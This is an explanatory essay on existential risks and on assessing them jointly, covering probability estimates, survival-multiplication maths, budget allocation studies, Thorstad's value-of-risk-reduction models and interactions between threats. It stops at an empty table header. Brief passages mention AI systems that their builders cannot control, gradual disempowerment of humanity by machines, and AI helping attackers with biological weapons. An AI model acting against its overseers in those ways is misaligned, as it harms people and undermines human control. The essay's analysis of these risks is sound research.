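# Responding jointly to existential risks, and the role of public information

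## Existential risks and the proposal to deal with them together

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophe can therefore be existential even if people survive it. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a policy report from an Oxford group close to the university's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the example of a disaster whose survivors can never rebuild society. The term "global catastrophic risk" is broader and covers any risk of very severe harm to civilisation worldwide, including harm from which it could recover.

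A regional nuclear war with 100 weapons would probably be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Some climate models suggest that its smoke would block enough sunlight to put two billion people at risk of starvation. The Global Priorities Project thinks that figure may be pessimistic, and considers a war of this size unlikely to end the species. If the survivors recovered, the catastrophe would not be existential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of extinction scenarios, similarly notes that humanity is not extinct in the strict sense if some people survive, even after billions of deaths or the collapse of civilisation.

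Much of the interest in the distinction goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only the second also prevents all future generations from existing. This is a moral argument that people can reasonably reject, as the Global Priorities Project concedes.

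### The main threats

**Artificial intelligence.** The worry is about systems that outperform people at all relevant intellectual tasks. Such a system might do grave harm because its builders could not make it behave as they intended, or it might destabilise politics and help people build other dangerous technologies. Some writers also fear that people will gradually hand over power to machines.

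The blast, fire and radiation of a nuclear war would probably not kill everyone even in the warring countries. The larger danger is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools the planet. In one model that the Global Priorities Project cites, an exchange of 4,000 weapons lowers temperatures by about 8°C and stops food production for four to five years, though people in parts of Australia and New Zealand might survive. These climate effects are very uncertain.

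**Pandemics.** Natural disease is unlikely to cause human extinction. Biologists attribute fewer than 4% of the 833 plant and animal extinctions recorded since 1500 to infection, and none of the mammals or amphibians among those cases had a global range. A pathogen that kills its hosts quickly also tends to limit its own spread, though an engineered one might kill quickly and still spread widely. The Global Priorities Project judged in 2017 that making a pathogen capable of existential harm was close to impossible, but that costs were falling fast.

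**Climate change.** The most likely levels of warming are very unlikely to cause extinction, so the existential risk comes from extreme warming. Warming of 11–12°C would make most of the planet uninhabitable. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said the chance of such extreme warming had fallen since 2017. Emissions are well below those in the worst of the standard scenarios, and climate scientists now put the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2.5–4°C, a narrower range than the earlier 1.5–4.5°C.

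**Asteroids and supervolcanoes.** Objects 10 km across, large enough to threaten everyone, strike Earth about once in 100 million years, and NASA believes it has found all the asteroids of that size. Supervolcanoes erupt far more often, with estimates ranging from once in 30,000 years to once in 130,000 years. An eruption would cool the planet by 3–5°C for several years and could kill a significant part of the world's population, though probably not all of it.

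### How likely these catastrophes are

The best-known figures are the personal estimates of the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. Ord asked readers to treat his numbers as orders of magnitude that could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, MichaelA, an early reader, thought it might be right to doubt even the order of magnitude, and could not tell which kinds of AI disaster Ord's AI estimate covered.

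The most systematic comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular threats and the rest "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the figures were 20% and 9%.

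| Threat | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Forecasting Research Institute: superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 (10%) | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 (3.3%) | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | 0.074% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | – |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) | – |
| Human-made risks nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 (3.3%) | – |
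| Total, including risks not listed | 1 in 6 (17%) | 1% |

Ord's figures include collapse and lasting tyranny as well as extinction, so the two columns measure slightly different things. This difference can hardly explain a gap of more than three-hundredfold on engineered pandemics, because the columns nearly agree on nuclear war.

There are reasons to distrust the tournament estimates too. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common. When the institute questioned members of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered their estimates by six orders of magnitude. Nobody has established how much this effect influenced the experts' answers.

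Events have not settled which group was right either. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across all the resolved questions, accuracy showed no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, so the experts' smaller error on AI is not a reason to put more trust in their higher risk estimates.

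Other estimates fall in between. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 paper with later updates, reports that users of the prediction site Metaculus put extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% as of March 2026, with about three of the five points coming from AI. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 study that reused the question. Ord has not issued new numbers, saying only in the 2024 talk that climate risk was down, nuclear risk was up, and pandemic and AI risks had changed in both directions.

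Estimates of the total risk range from about 1% to 17%. Even a 1% chance of losing some eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, not counting future generations. The case for taking these risks seriously therefore does not depend on Ord's estimates being right, though the case for prioritizing one risk over another may.

### Four calls for a joint response

Writers have treated these dangers as a single subject for some time. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) names Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* as the first non-fiction book to survey the whole range. Most demands that governments also treat them together are more recent.

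In 2017 the Global Priorities Project argued that reducing existential risk is a global public good. It benefits every country, whether or not that country helped to pay, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. Most of the beneficiaries are also not yet born and cannot vote. From more than 100 proposals, the project chose three: international rules for research on solar geoengineering (cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight), international exercises to prepare for severe engineered pandemics, and more attention to existential risk as such among diplomats and international bodies. Only the third addresses existential risks together, and the options for it ranged from a UN General Assembly resolution to a small UN office.

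The Commission for the Human Future's *CHF Roundtable Report March 2020* (2020) went much further. The commission, a group of Australian researchers and public figures, listed ten risks, including nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change, uncontrolled technology, overpopulation, chemical pollution, food insecurity and the failure to act on the other nine. It argued that because the risks are connected, governments must solve them together without making any of them worse. It asked every country to adopt "all-hazard" risk assessment and called on the world to prepare a plan for survival.

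The connections between the risks are not enough to show that they must be dealt with simultaneously. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt almost exclusively with damage to the ozone layer, nearly every state ratified it, and the layer is on course to recover by mid-century. The commission's list of ten existential risks also includes several that are very unlikely to cause human extinction, even though the commission defines an existential risk as one that could.

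In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement asking that the risk of extinction from AI be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", with pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement doesn't propose a budget, treaty or agency, though Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called for the level of effort that states had put into avoiding nuclear war. The statement cites threats already taken seriously to argue that AI should be too, and it would be a stretch to read it as a plan for handling all of them jointly.

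The Elders (2024), a group of former world leaders, released an open letter on 15 February 2024 with the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on risks from technology. Duncan (2024) reported in *Former world leaders call for 'long-view leadership' on threats to humanity* that more than 130 public figures, including Gordon Brown, were initial signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* covers climate, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI, with a separate request for each: finance for clean energy, new arms control talks, an equitable pandemic treaty and global governance of AI. It links these risks by arguing that leaders think in short political cycles. The letter has 2,672 signatures, while the same institute's 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which concerns AI alone, has 134,015. Publicity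 probably explains some of the difference, but these figures don't support the idea that people rally more readily to the combined cause.

### What "together" could mean

People who call for a joint response may be making any of three claims, and someone can accept one without the others.

The most modest version is that governments should assess the risks together, in a single exercise and on one scale, to see which are largest and how they interact. The Lowy Institute's *Existential risk is a whole-of-society challenge* describes an Australian proposal of this kind, a national risk assessment to connect work that is "effective but siloed". The assessment would leave every existing agency in place.

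A stronger claim is that money and talent should be allocated according to a single view of priorities. At present they are not. When the Lowy Institute examined it, the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had four staff and a budget of US$1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's. But a single view of priorities requires risk estimates that people accept. Ord's figures make engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters' figures make nuclear war about seven times as dangerous as engineered pandemics. Funders who trusted different sources would therefore set nearly opposite priorities. As MichaelA points out, priorities also depend on more than the size of a risk, since a large risk may be hard to reduce or may already have plenty of people working on it.

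The most demanding claim is that one institution should manage the risks. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* (2020) backs a team that wants to revise the UN Charter to give the UN binding powers to legislate, judge and enforce over catastrophic risks. States would keep most other functions. The Global Priorities Project suggested a far weaker UN office that would act as a coordinator and start inside an existing agency.

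"Joint response" is most useful as a name for assessing, funding and reducing several existential risks as one problem. It seems right for the definition to leave open whether a single body does this, because the four texts above agree so little on that question.

### The case for leaving each threat to specialists

The contrary view is that these threats have little in common beyond their worst outcome. One powerful country might deflect an asteroid alone, while avoiding nuclear war takes the cooperation of most or all states. The catastrophes could take anywhere from hours to centuries. They require largely different expertise, and the working institutions developed around particular problems, such as the World Health Organization for outbreaks and arms control treaties for warheads. On this view, a general office for existential risk would have less expertise than any of the bodies it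 coordinated.

The Global Priorities Project favoured exploring such an office but acknowledged that it might also do harm. The office could fight with other agencies over jurisdiction and compete with them for money. If it were weak, its existence might lead everyone else to think the problem was no longer their responsibility.

These are good objections to a single manager but much weaker ones to joint assessment. Neither a virologist nor an arms control negotiator has special knowledge of whether the next million should go to vaccines or to arms control. Some dangers also involve more than one specialism. Solar geoengineering is a climate measure, but if a war or a pandemic abruptly stopped it, very rapid warming would follow, and a climate scientist working alone cannot say how likely such a war is. Humanity also has to survive every one of these threats, so its overall chance of survival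 is found by multiplying the chances of surviving each.

### The claim about an informed public

A second proposition, that risk reduction works better when the public knows about the risks, often accompanies the first. It is at least as old as the atomic bomb. Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago in 1945, and two years later its cover introduced the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close humanity is to destroying itself. Another group, with many of the same members, set up in Washington to lobby officials directly. According to Beard and Bronson, the *Bulletin*'s founders chose to address the public because they thought public pressure was the key to political responsibility and education was the best way to produce it.

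The Commission for the Human Future holds much the same view today. It describes pressure from informed citizens as the best hope of abolishing nuclear weapons, and partly blames well-funded misinformation for the failure to act. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, works mainly by informing the public.

Psychological research partly supports the idea that people underrate these dangers without help. People judge a risk by how easily they can recall an example, and human extinction has no past example to recall. The scale of a harm also has little effect on their response. In a 1992 experiment described by the Global Priorities Project, people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

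Several things have to happen, however, before a public information campaign lowers a risk. People have to learn that a threat could cause extinction (awareness) and then rank it high among the problems they want government to deal with (salience). Politicians then have to respond with a policy that works. A campaign can succeed at the first step and fail at any later one. The Global Priorities Project aimed its own efforts mainly at diplomats and officials. It advised anyone planning a larger push for attention to consult widely first, because publicity is very hard to take back and a badly framed message could alienate the researchers whose cooperation the work depends on.

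## Why the total risk has to be considered as a whole

Because humanity has to survive every existential threat, what matters is the total risk, which is the probability that at least one existential catastrophe happens in a given period. The value of a measure against a single threat depends on how much it reduces the total risk.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Call the probability that the first threat causes an existential catastrophe this century r₁, the probability for the next one r₂, and so on up to rₙ. The chance of surviving the first threat is 1 − r₁. If the threats are independent, so that whether one strikes has no bearing on whether another does, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the separate chances:

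S = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ)

The total risk is 1 − S.

Suppose there are three independent risks of 10%, 5% and 2%. The chance of survival is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or 83.8%, so the total risk is 16.2%. Adding the three risks gives 17%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts cases in which two of the catastrophes would happen.

Removing the 10% risk raises the chance of survival to 93.1%, a gain of 9.3 percentage points. The gain is less than 10 points because one of the other threats would sometimes have struck anyway. Removing only the 5% risk gains 4.4 points, and removing only the 2% risk gains 1.7. These gains add up to 15.4 points, but removing all three risks gains 16.2, because each removal increases the gain from the next. For example, removing the 2% risk gains 1.7 points while the other two remain, but 2 points once they are gone.

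The two totals differ by less than one percentage point, and the difference is about as small with real estimates. Ord's figures for six categories of risk add up to 16.9%, while multiplying the survival chances gives a total risk of 16.1%.

### Threats with a common cause

Independence is only an assumption, and if the threats are linked, the total risk can lie anywhere between the largest single risk and the sum of all the risks. In the invented case, that range is 10% to 17%. The total is 10% if the two smaller catastrophes happen only in centuries when the largest one also happens, and 17% if no two of them can happen in the same century.

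That range is fairly narrow, but the value of particular measures can vary greatly within it. At the 10% end, removing both smaller risks gains nothing, because the largest catastrophe would have happened in every case where the smaller ones did.

When two threats share a cause, removing that cause can reduce the total risk more than eliminating one of the threats. Suppose that two threats each carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that both depend on whether there is a war between great powers, which has a 20% chance. Each threat has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe if there is a war, and a 5% chance if there isn't. If the threats are otherwise unrelated, the chance of surviving both is 82%, close to the 81% it would be if they were fully independent. Preventing the war would raise it to just over 90%, while eliminating one of the threats would raise it to 90%.

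A specialist on either threat would see only that peace cuts one risk from 10% to 5%. The war might not appear on a list of existential risks. Multiplying survival chances still works for linked threats if each is the chance of surviving one threat given that humanity has survived the others. But estimating those chances requires people who know about more than one threat.

### Dividing a budget between risks

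In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out how to divide a fixed budget among independent risks to maximize S. They describe each risk by s, the present chance of surviving it, and a, its "addressability", which is how much each unit of money raises that chance. Spending v on a risk raises the chance of surviving it from s to s + av.

An extra dollar spent on a risk raises the chance of surviving that risk, s, by a. It raises the chance of surviving all the risks, S, by a × S/s, because S/s is the chance of surviving the others. Since S is the same whichever risk receives the dollar, the dollar does the most good where the ratio s/a is lowest. Elga and colleagues call this ratio "complacency", because a high value means there is less reason to act.

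Spending on a risk raises its ratio. The best plan therefore starts with the lowest ratio and funds that risk until its ratio has risen to the level of the next lowest. From then on both receive money, and so on until the budget T runs out. If k risks end up with funding, each receives

v = T/k + (average ratio of the k risks − its own ratio)

and the others get nothing.

Suppose there is $100 million to spend on three very severe risks, and the chances of surviving them are 40%, 45% and 80%. Spending the whole budget on one risk would raise the chance of surviving it by 40, 30 or 10 percentage points, respectively. The ratios of survival chance to possible gain are 1, 1.5 and 8. The formula assigns $75 million to the first risk, $25 million to the second and nothing to the third, which raises the chance of surviving all three from 14.4% to 29.4%. An equal three-way split would raise it to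 24.4%.

The benefit of reducing a risk depends partly on the present chance of surviving it. Elga and colleagues consider two catastrophes with survival chances of 4% and 40%, which give a 1.6% chance of surviving both. Raising the 4% to 9% increases this overall chance to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% increases it to 3.2%. The 5-point improvement does more good than the 40-point one because it more than doubles the survival chance it applies to, while the 40-point improvement exactly doubles the other.

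To test whether people allocate money this way without help, Elga and colleagues recruited American adults online and asked them to imagine running an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. Each participant divided a hypothetical $100 million among three independent threats, knowing the probability of each disaster and how far the full budget would reduce it. They did this for six problems drawn from a set of 120. Across two experiments, 2,072 people finished the task and passed an attention check.

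Participants spread the money too evenly. On a measure of evenness that runs from 0 (everything on one threat) to about 1.10 (an equal split), the best allocations in the first experiment averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. That gap may be somewhat exaggerated if the researchers averaged people's allocations before measuring evenness, because an average of very different choices looks more even than the choices themselves.

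Judging by a simple model fitted to the answers, people's main mistake was giving the chance of survival only about a quarter of the weight it should have had. They gave addressability about four-fifths of the weight it should have had. Rewording the problems in terms of survival did not help, and neither did stating the factor by which the full budget would multiply each survival chance. Of the people who saw the version that stated this factor, 59% failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other versions.

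Elga and colleagues therefore advise showing decision makers complete portfolios rather than one measure at a time. Each portfolio would show how much goes to every risk and what the total risk would then be. This seems sensible, but they did not test it. Officials who work with probabilities might also do better than the study's participants, who were members of the public.

### When ranking measures one by one is good enough

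The experiment used much higher risks than most real-world estimates. Elga presented the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, using an example of three disasters with probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves a less than 0.1% chance of surviving all three. A reader, Vasco, objected that when every risk is 10% or less, the total reduction in risk is very nearly the sum of the separate reductions. A funder can then rank measures by how many percentage points of risk each removes per dollar.

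Elga largely agreed, and noted that Ord makes the same point in an appendix to *The Precipice*. If the chance of surviving one risk is 90% and the chance of surviving another is 99%, reducing the first risk by a small amount improves the overall chance of survival 10% more than reducing the second by the same amount. If the chance of surviving the first were 80%, the advantage would be about 24%. In practice, the costs of reducing different risks probably differ by much more than that.

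Elga and colleagues' own formula leads to the same conclusion when the risks are small. Suppose the chances of survival are 90%, 95% and 98%, as in the first invented case, and the whole budget could add one percentage point to any one of them. The best plan gives everything to the 10% risk, because its ratio remains the lowest even after it receives all the money. But if the budget were 20% more effective against the 2% risk, reducing it by 1.2 points instead of 1, the best plan would give everything to that risk, even though the 10% risk is five times as large.

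This defence of simple ranking depends on the risk estimates. For someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, reducing that risk by one percentage point is worth almost twice as much as reducing a 1% risk by the same amount.

Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, set out the ranking as a formula. Baum and Barrett are the founders of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. They define the expected cost-effectiveness of an action a as

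ECE(a) = [P(\*) − P(a)] × X / C(a)

P(\*) is the probability of a global catastrophe without an action, and P(a) is the probability with it. C(a) is the action's cost, and X is the severity of a global catastrophe. A $50 million programme that lowers the probability by 0.1 percentage points removes 0.002 points per million dollars. A $10 million programme that lowers it by 0.05 points removes 0.005 points per million dollars, so it is more cost-effective, although its total effect is smaller. X is the same for both programmes and cancels out, so comparing them does not require putting a value on the survival of humanity.

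The value at stake, X, cancels only if all the catastrophes are equally bad, and Baum and Barrett acknowledge that they are not. They think the differences may be smaller than Parfit supposed, because his comparison of the two wars assumes that survivors of the lesser one would rebuild, and they might not. They also point out that dividing X by X makes no clear sense if X is infinite.

When measures come in fixed sizes, choosing the most cost-effective one first may not reduce total risk the most. Baum and Barrett compare the choice to packing a knapsack, where one large valuable item may take the space of several smaller ones that are worth more together. For example, a funder with $100 million might have three options. One costs $60 million and removes 0.66 points of risk, and the other two cost $50 million each and remove 0.5 points each. The $60 million measure is the most cost-effective,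 but buying it leaves too little money for either of the others. Buying both $50 million measures instead removes a full point.

Baum and Barrett add that a large risk is not necessarily a good target, because the available measures might barely affect it or cost too much. They recommend judging "suites of actions" by their effect on total risk, partly because some measures reduce several risks and others reduce one while increasing another.

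### When prevention is expensive

Preventing a catastrophe might cost enough to make everyone noticeably poorer. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that separate cost-benefit tests can then give the wrong answer, even when each is correct on its own. The catastrophes in its model reduce consumption (what people have to live on) but do not end the species.

The simplest example has two dates, today and a future date when two catastrophes will happen unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption, so both together would leave a quarter of it. Welfare at each date is −1 divided by consumption, so a given loss of consumption lowers welfare more when people are already poor. If consumption starts at 1, doing nothing gives welfare of −1 today and −4 later, for a total of −5.

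Under these assumptions, society would give up to 40% of its consumption, at both dates, to avert one of the catastrophes. Suppose averting each one costs 35%. Judged separately, each project is worthwhile, since 40% is more than 35%. But society would give up only 60% to avert both, much less than twice 40%. Once society has averted the first catastrophe, averting the second is worth only a third of the remaining consumption, less than the 35% it costs. Welfare is −4.62 if society averts one catastrophe and −4.73 if it averts both, so it should avert exactly one.

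Martin and Pindyck sum up their general rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". If welfare is measured in suitable units, the benefits of several projects can be added together, but the costs compound because each new project takes its share from people whom earlier projects have already made poorer.

This can produce odd results. In another example, averting one large catastrophe is worth 50% of consumption and costs a third of it, while averting each of two smaller ones is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. If society could avert only one, it should choose the large one, and averting all three would be better still. But the best choice is to avert only the two smaller ones, so a government that started with the worst threat and worked down its list would make a mistake by averting the large one first.

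Martin and Pindyck also used admittedly rough figures to compare seven real threats: a very severe virus, a climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Each was worth averting when assessed alone. With moderate aversion to risk, the best policy averted all but the climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With stronger aversion, it averted the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) noted that practitioners had yet to adopt this approach, and that a full list of possible disasters might be too difficult to compile.

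Removing one existential risk makes it more worthwhile to remove the next, because people saved from one extinction are less likely to die in another. Martin and Pindyck's model gives the opposite result. People who no longer expect the first disaster will be better off in the future, so a second loss would hurt them less, and they have already paid for one project. Which effect applies depends on whether anyone survives the catastrophe, so a policy for global catastrophic risks that covers both recoverable and terminal disasters has to account for both effects.

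Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, later added deaths to the analysis and found that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10% or more of annual consumption. The risks of pandemics and economic disaster each made people willing to pay more to avoid the other.

Considering the total risk as a whole probably doesn't matter very much for current policy. Martin and Pindyck accept that ordinary cost-benefit tests work when projects are few and small compared with the economy, and the budget of the Biological Weapons Convention is far too small to change anyone's consumption. But many small projects could add up. If averting each of a large number of minor catastrophes were worth 2% of consumption and cost 1.5%, society should stop after averting 17 of them under moderate risk aversion, and after 6 under strong risk aversion.

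### What a safer century is worth

So far the comparison has covered a single period, but much of the argument for prioritizing existential risk concerns the long future that a catastrophe would cut off. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this future is worth much less than it seems if the risk stays high.

Thorstad starts with a simple model that Ord also used. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century also carries the same total risk r, and all existential catastrophes are extinctions. The expected value of the future is then

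v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which comes to v/r. Multiplying the two gives

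fr × v/r = fv

The answer does not depend on the risk r. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even removing it completely is worth only one century, because the original risk returns in the next century.

A fixed cut in percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. Taking one point off a 20% risk is worth a twentieth of a century, while taking one point off a 2% risk is worth half a century. In this model, a high risk that persists weakens the case for prioritizing existential risk, although people often argue that it deserves priority because it is high.

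Later centuries may be more valuable than this one, with more people leading better lives. That would make reducing risk now more valuable, but far more so when the risk is low. Thorstad considers a future in which value grows with the square of time. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and almost 50,000 if it is 0.2%.

Even one century, with ten billion people alive, contains a trillion years of human life, and a 10% cut in the risk would be worth a tenth of that. Thorstad accepts that the benefit to people alive today may justify some measures, but disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, for example, reducing poverty.

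### Why lasting gains depend on the total

A lasting reduction in risk is worth more than a temporary one. In the simple model, cutting the risk by a fraction f in every century is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. If r is 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries. A measure that removes only one threat can't achieve a 90% cut unless that threat makes up nearly all of the total risk.

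To see how much this matters, suppose that the three invented risks of 10%, 5% and 2% apply in every century and that a measure removes one of the threats for good.

| Threat removed permanently | Chance of surviving each century | Expected number of future centuries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 5.2 |
| The 2% risk | 85.5% | 5.9 |
| The 5% risk | 88.2% | 7.5 |
| The 10% risk | 93.1% | 13.5 |
| The 10% and 5% risks | 98.0% | 49 |

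Within one century, the gain from removing both risks is close to the sum of the gains from removing each alone. Over the long run, it is much larger than that sum. Removing only the 10% risk adds about 8 centuries and removing only the 5% risk adds about 2, but removing both adds almost 44. This is because any serious threat that remains limits the gain from ending the others.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies this to a well-known biosecurity estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered a programme that costs $250 billion and reduces the risk of biological extinction by 1%, and assumed that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for a million years. In one version of their estimate, the programme saves a year of human life for between $18 and $50.

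That calculation does not include other threats. If b is the biological risk and r the total risk, both per century, a permanent 1% cut in b adds a trillion × 0.01b / [r(r − 0.01b)] years of life. A cut that lasts only one century adds a trillion × 0.01b / r. Both formulas divide by the total risk, and the permanent one divides by roughly its square.

| Duration of the 1% cut | Cost per life-year if total risk is 20% per century | Cost per life-year if total risk is 1% per century |
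|---|---|---|
| All centuries | $7,100–20,000 | $18–50 |
| This century only | $35,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |

Thorstad compares these figures with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. Only the permanent cut in a world with a low total risk costs less. Other versions of the original estimate used higher or lower biological risks and gave very different costs, so the amounts deserve little trust. It is more certain that a biosecurity programme saves more future life for the same money if somebody else is reducing the risks from AI and nuclear war, because this follows from the formula.

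Keeping the total risk low for a long time also takes the cooperation of people who aren't yet born. If the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century and the risk this century is one in ten, about 100,000 later centuries would have to be free of risk to make up for it.

### Is the danger temporary?

The usual reply to Thorstad is that the risk won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the means to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control them. If humanity gets through that period, the risk might fall very low and stay there. Surviving this century would then make a long future likely, and the simple model would badly understate the value of survival.

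Thorstad accepts the logic and calculates how much it would change the value of reducing risk. If the risk is 20% per century during the perilous period, a measure that cuts this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 centuries in the simple model. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, the measure is worth 16 centuries, or 160 if the risk falls to 0.01%. But if the danger lasts ten centuries before the risk falls to 0.1%, the value drops to 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, the value is back to 0.1.

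In Thorstad's analogy, a person who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but can expect a long life afterwards, should do a great deal to survive the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted all year, the person would almost certainly die before the year ended, even after surviving the weekend, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

The reply therefore needs a danger that is both short and followed by great safety. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect this and finds them weak:

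- Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains in much detail how wisdom would reduce the risk so far or so soon.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model has richer societies spending more on safety, because they have more to lose and less need for extra consumption. It treats consumption as the source of risk, though, whereas the danger from AI and engineered pathogens comes from technology. It also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety.
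- Settlements on other planets would protect humanity against asteroids. They would be much less use in the near future against a hostile AI or a deliberately spread disease.

Thorstad leaves out a fourth possibility, that advanced AI could end the perilous period by managing the other risks. This omission is significant for anyone who expects such systems soon.

The doubts are reasonable, but they don't show that a short perilous period is very unlikely, and the reply may hold even if one is unlikely. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%, and otherwise accepted the simple model, would still value the 10% cut at about 16 centuries. The disagreement is about whether that chance is closer to one in ten or one in ten thousand, and nobody has good evidence either way.

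### Joint assessment and concentrated spending

A funder with a modest budget who wants to improve humanity's odds of surviving this century has more reason to concentrate its money than to spread it. If no single risk is much above 10%, the next dollar should go to the measure that removes the most risk for the money. That measure may well address one of the smaller threats. The main reason to spread money more widely is that the first few million dollars spent on a neglected threat probably achieve more than the next few. Elga and colleagues left these diminishing returns out of their model for simplicity.

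A funder looking for the cheapest way to reduce risk still needs a joint assessment, because comparing the options requires estimating the different risks on one scale. Those estimates are poor, but a joint assessment could at least show which measures look like good value under both Ord's figures and the superforecasters', and which do so under only one set.

The case for setting targets for total risk is stronger when the aim is lasting safety. A total of 0.1% per century, the level in Thorstad's more hopeful examples, requires every individual risk to be at or below 0.1%. Eliminating the danger from AI would not achieve that if engineered pandemics still carried a risk of 3% per century. A government could reasonably spend most of this year's money on one threat, but it would still need a plan for all the others.

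## How one danger changes another, and measures that reduce several

A plan that covers every threat has to account for how they affect one another. Two threats can have a common cause, one can make another easier to bring about, one catastrophe can set off the next, and a remedy for one threat can make another worse. The evidence for these links is very uneven. Researchers have measured some of the steps in experiments or found them in historical records, while others are little more than plausible stories.

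### Great-power rivalry as a shared cause

A risk factor is a condition that makes catastrophes more likely or worse without being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, but rivalry short of war might also raise the risks from AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics together. If two powers each believe that AI will decide which of them dominates the other, both rush to develop it because they fear falling behind while they test for safety. Mistrust also makes it harder for them to agree on limits for weapons, and it raises the chance of a war in which they might use their nuclear arsenals or develop new biological weapons.

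Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) describe most of this chain in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They point out that the fear of losing a race may be enough to discourage precautions, even if there is no race. As an example of this fear, they quote the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which thought that America's technological lead was under threat. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) treat competitive pressure as an "amplifier" that makes every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe.

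This link is conjecture. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call it a hypothesis, and they did not try to weigh it against the good that AI might do. Nuclear-armed great powers have never fought a full-scale war, so there is no record from which to estimate how much their rivalry adds to each risk. The earlier example, in which a war raised two risks from 5% to 30%, used invented numbers because there are no good real ones.

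### AI as a help to attackers

There is much better evidence that AI could make biological attacks easier. An attacker has to choose or design a pathogen, obtain it, grow it and release it, and most of these steps take expertise that few people have. AI can explain published methods, suggest why an experiment failed and let unskilled people run specialised design software through a chat window. If more people can complete every step, it is more likely that one of them will want to cause a catastrophe.

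The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence published before December 2025, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its main findings on this link come from four kinds of test.

| What researchers tested | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
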